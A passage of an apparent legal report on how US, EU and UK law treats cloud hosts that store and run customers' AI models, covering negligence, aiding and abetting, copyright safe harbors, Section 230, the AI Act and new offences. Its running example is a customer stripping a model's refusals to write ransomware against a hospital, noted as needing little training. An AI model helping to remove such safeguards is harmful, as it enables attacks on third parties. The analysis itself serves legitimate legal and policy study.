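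A federal judge in California accepted a similar reply in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of a stock fraud sued Meta over advertisements that the fraudsters had allegedly made with Meta's AI tools. The judge required no special relationship because Meta had allegedly done more than "sit idle" (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). But in June the judge dismissed the case because a federal securities statute barred the claims, so the negligence theory never went to trial.

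A specific warning to the host would strengthen the hospital's case. Under the rule of negligent entrustment, someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk can be liable for the crash. Courts developed this rule for physical objects, but a host that kept running a model for a customer it knew was writing ransomware would be in a similar position to the car's lender.

To decide whether the host breached a duty, a court might use a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. In its modern form, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

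*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose that testing every upload and following up the failures would cost a host $200,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of a $10 million attack by five percentage points. The expected saving is $500,000, so leaving out the tests would be negligent. If most criminals would simply run the same file elsewhere, the tests might lower the chance by only one point. The saving would then be $100,000, and the host could reasonably leave them out. Real cases don't come with such neat figures, and *B* would also have to include the harm to honest customers whom the host turned away.

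Causation is also difficult to prove because the attacker could easily have moved to another host. The hospital has to show that the attack probably wouldn't have happened if the host had taken care. It also has to connect the ransomware to the host's machines, which may be impossible if the host stored no prompts.

The patient may have a better claim than the hospital. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties who have no contract, and most of the hospital's loss is financial. The restriction wouldn't apply to the patient's claim, because the patient suffered a physical injury.

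### Aiding and abetting

A person who knowingly gives substantial help to a wrongdoer can be liable for the wrong. The leading modern decision is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, from May 2023. An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money but did too little to remove it.

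The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It started from a 1983 case about a woman who kept the books for a burglar. Under that case, someone else must have committed a wrongful act, and the defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity and have given knowing and substantial assistance. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023), the Court considered "knowing" and "substantial" together, so weak proof of one calls for stronger proof of the other. Failing to act is usually not enough. The companies had only general knowledge of the group's activity, gave it the same service as everyone else, and had no particular connection to the attack.

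The Court said that a business might still be liable for aiding and abetting if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold "dangerous wares" to a known terrorist group. For comparison, it cited a 1943 case about a company that had mailed a doctor far more morphine than any ordinary practice could use.

By this reasoning, the host that had no sign of trouble isn't liable, even if it knew that some criminals probably used its service. The warned host is at much greater risk because it knew which customer was committing which crime and kept running the model used to commit it. It could still argue that it treated this customer like any other, but that argument is weaker the more useful the model was to the attack.

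Advertising models that never refuse probably isn't enough by itself to make a host liable for its customers' crimes. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (June 2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, and of designing and marketing guns to appeal to drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and many law-abiding people bought the same guns. A host could likewise point to the security analysts among its customers. The advertisement would matter more if the host had posted it on a forum for extortion gangs, or had told customers that nobody would answer police inquiries.

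Both decisions interpret federal statutes. The hospital would probably sue under state law, and state courts often find the Supreme Court's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### Product liability

A business that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful. The patient would have to prove that the host supplied a product, that it was defective when it left the host's control, and that the defect caused the injury.

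The host would argue that it sells a service and that the model belongs to the customer. Courts have disagreed about similar arguments. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for a defective battery that another company had sold through its website, while courts in some other states have refused to treat Amazon as the seller. The comparison to Amazon is closer when the model comes from the host's own catalog than when only the customer chose it.

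Proving a defect would also be difficult, because a model that its maker altered to answer every request is working as intended when it writes ransomware. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and the patient could propose the same service with an output filter. A filter that blocked all malware would make the service much less useful to the firm's analysts, so a court would have to weigh their needs against the danger to others.

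The most relevant ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued Google and the maker of a chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims go ahead, at least for harm from the app's design. The judge also allowed claims that Google had supplied a component and had aided and abetted the app's maker. The mother alleged that Google had provided money, staff and AI technology as well as cloud infrastructure, and that it knew about the dangers from its own research. Few hosts are this involved with a customer. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much the cloud service mattered.

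### Copyright infringement after *Cox v. Sony*

The hospital has no copyright claim, but a record company might if another customer's model reproduced its songs. The company would have to prove that it owned the copyright and that someone had copied protected parts of the songs. It would then have to show why the host is liable for the copying.

One way a cloud provider can be liable for a customer's copyright infringement is contributory infringement, which the Supreme Court narrowed on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were illegally sharing music. In those two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

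All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas wrote the majority opinion for seven of them, and Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* quotes its central passages. The opinion holds that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing either that the provider "induced the infringement" through active encouragement or that the service "is tailored to that infringement", meaning that it has no other substantial use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew a customer would infringe and kept serving that customer.

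Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, in which near-certain knowledge can sometimes prove intent. They thought Cox lacked that knowledge because a notice identified only an internet connection, which a whole household or hospital might share. A host can often know more, since it can see which account owns a model and perhaps what the model wrote. The warned host might therefore have lost under their approach, though if someone used stolen credentials, the account could identify that person no better than a shared connection would.

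| The host | Aiding and abetting, by the reasoning in *Taamneh* | Contributory copyright infringement, under *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| **Knew nothing** | Not liable | Not liable |
| **Received a specific warning** | Possibly liable if it kept serving the customer | Not liable for knowledge alone |
| **Advertised unrestricted models** | Probably not liable, unless it courted criminals or knew of a particular crime | Liable if it promoted infringement or its service had no other substantial use |

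The advertisement would need to go further than "unrestricted", which doesn't mean "infringing", for example by promising free copies of popular songs. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court relied on evidence that file-sharing companies sought out former users of Napster (an earlier music-swapping service), built no filters, and earned more as people shared more. The Court added that the lack of filters alone would not have been enough for liability.

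*Cox* is a copyright decision, so it doesn't settle the hospital's claim, though defendants in other fields will probably cite it. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' infringement. Ochoa points out that the majority borrowed a rule made for video recorders, whose maker had no contact with buyers after the sale. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it.

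Copyright owners can also claim vicarious infringement, which doesn't require knowledge of the infringement. The defendant must have the right and ability to stop the infringement and must profit directly from it. Hosts' terms let them suspend customers, so the dispute would be about profit. An appeals court rejected this claim against Cox because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. A host that bills by the token earns money from every infringing answer, which looks like a more direct profit, but it would earn the same from a lawful answer of equal length.

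Finally, the record company could accuse the host of making the copies itself. Many courts require a deliberate act by the defendant, and there may be none when a machine automatically carries out a customer's command. Ochoa still considers direct liability a real risk for companies that store customers' files, because neither ignorance nor good intentions would protect them.

### The copyright safe harbor and model weights

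The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a company from paying damages for infringing material that it stores for its users. To qualify, the company must register a contact for complaints, have a reasonable policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and remove infringing material promptly once it knows about the material or receives a proper notice.

For weights, the process would start with a notice that named the songs and identified the model. The host would disable the model and tell the customer, who could send a counter-notice if the complaint was mistaken. If the customer did so, the host would restore the model 10 to 14 business days later unless the record company sued. The law doesn't require the host to look for other copies, and courts have generally held that a host must remove material only when it knows that specific material is infringing. A notice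 about one derivative therefore wouldn't require the host to fingerprint every other upload.

The process assumes that the weights themselves infringe, which is unsettled. The US Copyright Office concluded in a May 2025 pre-publication report that weights may count as copies if the model has memorized substantial parts of protected works. An adapter trained to reproduce one singer's lyrics might qualify, while a general model that occasionally quoted a line probably wouldn't.

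It is even less clear whether the safe harbor covers a model's answers. The safe harbor applies to infringement that results from storing material at a user's direction, and courts have extended it to automatic steps that make stored files accessible, such as converting a video to another format. A model that writes out a song goes further than making a stored file accessible, because no stored file contains the song in readable form.

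A host that can't read its customers' weights could still comply with the copyright safe harbor, because it can disable a deployment without opening the files. Even after *Cox*, hosts have a considerable incentive to comply, because courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 100 songs, that would be between $75,000 and $3 million, or up to $15 million if willful. The safe harbor covers only copyright, so it wouldn't protect a host from claims over ransomware.

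### Section 230 and whose words an answer is

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main law protecting online services from claims over what their users post. It applies when the defendant runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the "publisher or speaker" of information, and someone else provided that information. It doesn't cover federal criminal cases or intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't protect the host against the record company.

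The dispute about AI mostly concerns whether the information came from somebody else. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of that information. Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes the view that a chatbot is the speaker of its own answers, so the company behind it can't blame a user.

The *Bouck* judge took a similar view of Meta's advertising tools. The fraudsters supplied the idea, but the judge considered the new wording Meta's creation. On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which fraudsters had written the advertisements themselves and Meta's algorithms had only spread them. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that the *Bouck* claims for negligence, aiding and abetting fraud, and unjust enrichment initially went ahead.

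A host of customer-supplied weights has a better argument than Meta did that the model's answer was entirely someone else's. Meta provided the model as well as the machines, whereas this host's customer provided the weights and the prompt. The host performed the calculations they called for, much as a print shop prints a customer's file. This argument would be much weaker if the host had picked the base model, run the fine-tuning and added its own system prompt.

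*A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes EZ Lynk's product as a type of app store for "tunes", files that customize vehicles. Some tunes switched off emissions controls, and the government sued the company in *United States v. EZ Lynk*. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but an appeals court revived it in August 2025 because the government had alleged that EZ Lynk helped the makers of those tunes develop them. A host that gave technical advice to people removing a model's refusals might lose its Section 230 protection in the same way, while one that only stored the modified model might not.

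The hospital could also avoid the question of authorship by arguing that its claim is not about publishing. The host showed the ransomware only to the customer who asked for it. The alleged wrong is supplying computing power to a criminal, and the hospital could make the same complaint about a rented machine that produced no text. Courts have sometimes allowed claims that target a company's own conduct, but they look closely at whether the harm came from the content.

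Section 230 may also end fewer cases early than it used to. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says courts have become more reluctant to apply the law to generative AI before hearing evidence. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 gives companies a defense against liability but not immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, criticize the ruling because they see ending weak cases quickly as the law's main benefit. For a small inference platform, the cost of a long case could matter as much as the verdict.

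### Reporting child sexual abuse material

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. The duty covers companies that sell storage or computing to the public, so it applies to every kind of host. A company that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 for a first failure, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. Later failures carry higher maximum fines.

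The same statute expressly exempts providers from any duty to monitor customers or search for the material. The exemption is partly a constitutional precaution. If the government required companies to search, courts might treat them as its agents, and defendants could ask judges to exclude evidence that the companies found without a warrant. A host that rents out machines whose memory it can't read therefore doesn't violate the reporting requirement by remaining unaware of such material on them.

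Federal child pornography law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones, although constitutional challenges remain possible in some cases. It is less clear whether the law covers model weights. Its definition of an image includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", which lawmakers wrote with ordinary picture files in mind. A prosecutor might argue that this definition also covers an adapter trained to depict a particular child, but no court appears to have decided the question. A host cannot simply test a model by generating such images, because producing or possessing them is generally a crime.

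### Does checking create liability?

Some lawyers worry that a company that looks for wrongdoing can no longer deny knowing about it. In 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 partly to reverse that result. The law also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, which should help a host whose customer sues over a deleted model.

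The legal effect of checking customers' models depends on the claim. For contributory copyright infringement, *Cox* removed most of the risk that checking would create liability, because a host is no longer liable for infringement it knows about but does not encourage. A host that finds an infringing model must still remove it to keep the safe harbor, and a host that finds child sexual abuse material must report it.

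A host's knowledge matters most in claims of aiding and abetting. If the host's classifier flags the firm's ransomware, a reviewer confirms it and the host suspends the account, the host is less exposed to liability than if it had never checked. If the host does nothing after the reviewer confirms the ransomware, the reviewer's finding becomes the hospital's best evidence that the host knew about it.

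It is harder to judge whether unread alerts count as knowledge. Meta told the *Bouck* court that only software had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements. The judge answered that Meta couldn't choose automated review and then claim to have "no idea what was going on". Goldman calls this treatment superficial because it doesn't explain when a machine's output counts as a company's knowledge. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, who analyzed the ruling for the law firm Katten, think someone accusing a platform of assisting false advertising would probably have to prove knowledge beyond what routine review provides. If other courts followed the *Bouck* judge instead, they might treat a host with 10,000 unread alerts as knowing about all of them, which would give hosts a reason to switch off the classifier.

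A host can also risk liability by avoiding knowledge of misuse. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case that Ochoa discusses, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness can take the place of knowledge. The defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A host that never installed a classifier wouldn't meet this test, but one that received the earlier victim's email and told its staff not to open the attachment might.

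Ignorance is an even weaker defense to negligence, because courts ask what a reasonable host would have known. A company that undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing so carelessly, but usually only if it made the danger worse or someone relied on its protection. The hospital had probably never heard of the host and so would not have relied on it. A general policy against abuse wouldn't amount to a promise. The judge in *Bouck* read Meta's ban on scams as a duty on users that Meta had not bound itself to enforce.

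A host's fear of checking is justified mainly if it collects warnings it cannot handle. Checking carries much less legal risk for a host that can investigate what it finds and acts on the results.

### Recent laws, bills and lawsuits

The best-known state AI safety laws don't cover hosts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a standard estimate (six operations for each parameter and training token), a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3.3, took about 6 × 10²⁴, one-sixteenth of the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also regulates large developers. Neither law includes the duties for operators of computing clusters that were in the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024.

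Laws against sexual deepfakes reach further down the chain.

| Law or bill | Status | Does it reach a host of customers' weights? |
|---|---|---|
| **Minnesota's nudification law** | Took effect in August 2026; xAI has sued to block it | Possibly, if the host "controls" the service |
| **California's AB 621** | Took effect in January 2026 | Yes, if it keeps serving a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence |
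| **Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act** | Removal duty began in May 2026 | Mainly public forums, and for images rather than weights |
| **Federal AI LEAD Act** | Introduced in September 2025 | Possibly, as a "deployer" |

Minnesota's law forbids anyone who "owns or controls" a website, software or other service from letting users "nudify" an image, according to the Minnesota House's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. An inference platform that ran a customer's image model might count as controlling the service, and the central prohibition doesn't mention whether the operator knew of the use. The law makes an exception for tools that demand substantial technical or artistic skill (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Nudification technology*). Victims can sue, and the state can seek penalties. But the law leaves Section 230 protections unchanged (Minnesota Legislature, 2026), so a host would probably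 argue that the customer supplied the offending content. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) supports some objections to the law's breadth, though the judge in xAI's case asked why the company had waited three months to sue.

Under California's AB 621, if a victim or public prosecutor sends a company evidence that its services keep a deepfake pornography site running, the company has 30 days to stop providing them. If it continues after that, the law presumes that it is knowingly helping the site. A host that had never received such evidence wouldn't face this presumption. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* notes that Texas has also passed a law aimed at operators of nudification services.

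Congress has done less. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and allow suits against developers and, on narrower grounds, against deployers, meaning those who use or operate a system. Those grounds, such as substantially modifying a system or deliberately misusing it, fit the customer better than the host. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, but it is a discussion draft and creates no duties for anyone. Industry, civil society and labor groups have opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Remote Access Security Act would affect hosts directly, but through export licenses rather than liability to victims.

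The lawsuits of 2026 have mostly targeted companies that make models. In July, Google failed to end a case over false statements that its AI had allegedly made about the activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Plaintiffs in a class action blame SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and Stability AI for sexual images of them as children (Huo, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, 2026). Meanwhile, xAI was suing a man who had allegedly used its Grok chatbot to make such material, arguing that the user was responsible (Stanciuc, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026).

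Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed in San Francisco in November, names Google among its defendants. Google runs one of the largest clouds, but the nonprofits are suing it as a "Frontier AI Company", not over models supplied by its cloud customers.

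## Duties and liability in EU and UK law

Several EU laws could apply to a cloud provider that hosts customers' models, but none makes it responsible for everything those models do. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply or use AI, and the Digital Services Act conditionally protects hosts from liability for what customers store. New EU product liability rules start on 9 December 2026, and copyright law may treat a model's weights as copies of the works it was trained on. The United Kingdom has its own rules, including a new offence aimed at models built to produce images of child sexual abuse.

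### Does a host have a role under the AI Act?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. A distributor, further down the supply chain, makes an AI system available in the EU. One company can hold several roles.

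The Act also distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. This matters to hosts because the Act's distributor role covers systems but not models. A host that passed on a complete system could be a distributor, but a distributor's duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants.

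Storing weights doesn't make a host their provider either. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a developer who uploads a model to another company's online repository, and it treats the developer as the provider. The table shows how the definitions most likely apply to the five kinds of hosting service. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of them.

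| Service | Likely role of the host | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw compute rental** | None | The customer assembles and runs the whole system |
| **Customer container** | Probably none | The customer supplies the serving program as well as the model |
| **Dedicated endpoint** | Possibly provider of the system | The host's software turns the weights into a working service |
| **Serverless import** | Possibly provider of the system | The same, and requests go through the host's own shared service |
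| **Hosted fine-tuning** | None for the new model, unless the host offers it under its own name | The customer decides what to train and why |

A host that runs its own classifier over customers' prompts is also a deployer of that classifier, but not of the customer's model, because it doesn't use that model for its own purposes.

The German cloud company IONOS accepts in its document *European Union AI Act* that it is the provider of the AI system through which it sells open-weight models, even when it hasn't modified the models. Its reason is that it runs them on its own infrastructure and offers them under its own name through its own API. In its account, the developers remain providers of the models, and customers are deployers who may become providers of systems they build.

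IONOS's account covers only the models in its own catalog. Part of its reasoning also applies to a host that imports a customer's weights, because that host owns the infrastructure and the API too. But the host hasn't chosen the model or offered it to anyone else. If the small firm uploaded its Llama derivative for its own analysts, it would be easier to argue that the firm had built a system from rented parts. The host's position would be weaker if it advertised the customer's model to the public alongside its own models.

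The provider of a system that generates text or images must mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect. Since 1 December 2026, IONOS has put an invisible statistical watermark in the text its models generate, including code, and customers can't turn it off. A host could do the same for an imported model if it runs the serving software, but not if it only rents out the machine, because the customer's software then selects the words.

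Such a mark might even help the hospital. If the ransomware carried one, the police could ask IONOS to confirm that its service had produced the code, which is otherwise very hard to prove. But the check doesn't show which customer requested the code, and editing the code can remove the mark.

### Dates and amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July and mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

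The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. They will affect hosts indirectly, because a company that supplies services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information and technical help it will give. The Act's preamble mentions model training among such services, so a host that fine-tunes a recruitment model for a customer should expect to sign such an agreement.

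On 2 December 2026, the Act also began to ban AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Like the Act's older bans, these apply to those who market such a system, put it into service or use it. That describes the customer better than the host, unless the host counts as the system's provider.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

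Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold.

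Suppose a customer fine-tunes Llama 3.3 70B on a host's machines, using 100 million tokens of its own documents. At six operations per parameter and token, the job takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The same formula gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the original training, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The customer's job would have to be 50,000 times larger to reach it. That would mean training on five trillion tokens, which would take about 1.5 million hours on an NVIDIA H100 chip.

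The guidelines also give fixed thresholds. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that these apply only when the modifier can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists them as a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, but presents them as if they were part of the normal test. Under the fixed threshold, the customer in the example would become a provider after training on about 79 billion tokens instead of five trillion. Meta publishes the size of Llama 3.3 and of its training data, so this customer can estimate the original figure and use the higher threshold.

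If a customer did cross that threshold and put the model on the market, the customer would be the new provider, since it chose the data and the purpose. Its duties would cover only the modification: technical documentation, a summary of the added training data and a copyright policy. For a model with systemic risk, the customer would have the full set of duties and have to notify the Commission. The host, which would have supplied machines and perhaps the base model, would become the provider only if it had the model trained for its own business and sold it under its own name.

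The compute test is a poor measure of the danger in this report's example, because removing a model's refusals can take almost no training, far below any threshold. The underlying question is whether the change was significant, and compute is only an indication of that, so the Commission could in theory treat such an edit as significant. That would be hard to argue for Llama 3.3, whose training used less than the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The altered model will therefore probably have no new provider.

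### The hosting safe harbor

The Digital Services Act (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065) counts cloud computing among hosting services. A host is not liable for illegal information it stores at a customer's request if it doesn't know about the information, or if it acts quickly to remove or disable it on finding out. In a claim for damages, the host can also lose this protection by knowing facts that make the illegality obvious. The protection covers all kinds of illegal content, whereas American law has separate rules for copyright and other claims. Losing the protection does not in itself make a host liable, so a hospital suing its host would still have to prove its case under national law.

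The Act also bars authorities from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. So a member state could not order every host to run a classifier over every prompt. A national law requiring hosts to test every uploaded model would probably face the same objection.

Courts can still order narrower searches. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about an insulting post, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove identical copies of unlawful content. An order may also cover equivalent content if the host can find it automatically, without having to judge each case itself. By analogy, a court could order a host to delete an illegal model and any exact copies, which a hash check would find. A fingerprint match would be a weaker basis for such an order, because someone would have to judge whether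 the related model was illegal too.

A host that voluntarily checks the content it hosts doesn't lose its protection from liability merely for checking, provided it does so in good faith and with care. It still has to act on what it finds.

The Act sets out how outsiders can complain. In a notice to the host, the hospital would explain what was illegal and exactly where it was, give its contact details and confirm that it was acting in good faith. The host would acknowledge the notice, decide promptly and tell the hospital the result. If the host disabled the model or suspended the customer, it would have to give the customer its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision.

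The hospital would struggle to write this notice because it has no web address for a model on a private endpoint and may know only that the ransomware looked machine-written. It would also need to base its complaint on the ransomware and the extortion, which are illegal, because no EU law bans a model merely for lacking refusals.

A host that learns of the attack may have to tell the police, because the Act requires hosts to report promptly any information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. An attack that shuts down an emergency department could easily qualify. The duty begins when the host becomes aware of the information, so it doesn't require the host to search for it.

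Hosts in the EU must also publish yearly reports on the notices they receive and the content or accounts they restrict. Small companies are exempt, which would cover some inference platforms. The Act does not require other hosts to count uploaded models separately.

### Weights, answers and who supplied them

The safe harbor protects the storage of information "provided by" a customer. Uploaded weights fit that description well, since the customer chose the file and asked the host to store it. Weights from hosted fine-tuning are a slightly harder case because, although the customer provided the training data, the host's machines produced the new weights and the host often supplied the base model.

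A model's answers are much harder to fit within the safe harbor. If the host keeps no outputs, there may be no stored information for it to cover. As under Section 230 in the United States, it is also unclear whether the answer comes from the customer or the host. However, the Act's preamble extends the protection to hosts that confine themselves to the neutral, "merely technical and automatic processing" of customers' information, and running a customer's model on request could fit that description.

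The description becomes less convincing as the host does more. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose the safe harbor if it helped sellers present or promote their offers, because that gave it knowledge of the offers or control over them. Involvement that could make a host lose its Section 230 protection, such as advising customers on removing refusals, might count as a similarly active role. A host that applies the same serving software to every upload would have a better case for the safe harbor, though the Court of Justice would have to decide whether even that host's outputs count as the customer's information.

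### The new Product Liability Directive

The patient whose surgery the attack delayed can seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which lets individuals claim for death, injury, and damage to private property or data without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive. The hospital can't use the new directive, and since the Commission dropped a companion proposal on AI liability in 2025, it would have to rely on national negligence law.

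The directive treats software as a product, even when people use it over the cloud. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has it developed, or puts their own name on it. A host that sells a model under its own brand could therefore be a manufacturer. So could a provider under the AI Act, which IONOS says it is. A host that only stores and runs a customer's model hasn't developed it or put its name on it.

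That host could still be liable as the maker of a component. Components include digital services that a product needs to work. Suppose a startup sells an app that reads doctors' notes and suggests doses, and the app can't work without the dedicated endpoint that runs its model. If the host's serving software cut off the end of long notes and a patient received ten times the right dose, the patient could claim against the startup, the host or both. If the serving software worked properly and the model suggested the wrong dose, the defect would be in the startup's product and the host's component wouldn't have caused it. A company that rented out bare machines would probably argue that its service was closer to an internet connection, which the directive's preamble excludes.

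The ransomware case is much weaker. The patient would have to show that something the host supplied was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and the serving software did what it was meant to do. The patient would have a stronger claim against whoever removed the model's refusals. Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer, and a change can be substantial because it increases the risk beyond what the original maker had assessed. An edit that uses too little compute to make anyone responsible under the AI Act's test could therefore still make the person who supplies the altered model a manufacturer under the directive. However, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may cover a hobbyist who posts an altered model on Hugging Face.

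The rules on evidence would also help the patient. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant records, and it must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. This gives a host with logs a reason to produce them. If a host never kept any prompts, its failure to disclose them shouldn't count against it.

The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs these claims. It is unsettled whether that act covers software delivered over the internet.

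### The UK's offence on image generators

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the EU's older safe harbor for hosts in regulations from 2002, but the EU's ban on general monitoring duties no longer limits what Parliament can require. Parliament's most direct rule about harmful models is section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The section will make it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the definition should cover weights, adapters and endpoints. The maximum sentence is five years. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

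According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on child sexual abuse material, from May 2026, the offence targets people who optimize ordinary models to produce such material, for example by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some of whom sell the results. It was already illegal to make or possess the images, but not the tuned models. The government promises that the offence won't criminalize AI developers whose models other people misuse.

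The offence was not in force when the Act became law in spring 2026, and the official text of Part 5 still listed it as not in force on 25 August. By mid-October, ministers had made at least three sets of regulations bringing other parts of the Act into force, so the offence's status could have changed since August.

A company that provides an internet service commits no offence by storing a user's information if it didn't know that the information was or contained an image generator, and promptly removed it or disabled access on finding out. A host could therefore store an encrypted adapter for years without breaking the law. This exemption closely follows the EU's safe harbor.

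The exemption mentions storing, but a managed inference service also runs the model. A prosecutor could argue that the endpoint is itself a service for creating the images and that the host is supplying it. The host would then need a different defense and would have to prove that it neither knew nor had "cause to suspect" what it was supplying, which is a stricter test than knowledge alone. A file name, a complaint or a series of classifier alerts might give a host cause to suspect, even if nobody had read them. Hosted fine-tuning adds a risk because this defense doesn't cover making or adapting a generator. The host would have to argue that the customer adapted the model and that the host's machines only carried out the customer's instructions.

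Company officers who consent to or connive in the offence can be prosecuted as well as the company. Another section of the Act, described by Kingsley Napley (2026), makes a company criminally liable whenever a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their authority. If a host's head of safety learned of such a model and deliberately left it running, the company could also be charged.

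As in the United States, a host can't simply generate such images to test a suspicious model. The UK government acknowledged in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that this had kept developers from testing their safeguards. The Act lets ministers authorize suitable organizations to hold such models for testing. A host would need that authorization or have to rely on an authorized organization.

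A similar offence, in section 99 of the Act, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It is a crime to make or supply a tool for producing fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the supplier was providing the tool for that use. Hosts have the same exemption for storage. Outside that exemption, a defendant has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use of the tool on people who hadn't consented. A host that ran a customer's "undressing" model could hardly prove this without at least an output filter. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offence in October.

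### Do weights contain copies?

For most models, the legal risk in simply storing the file comes from copyright. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about it within a week.

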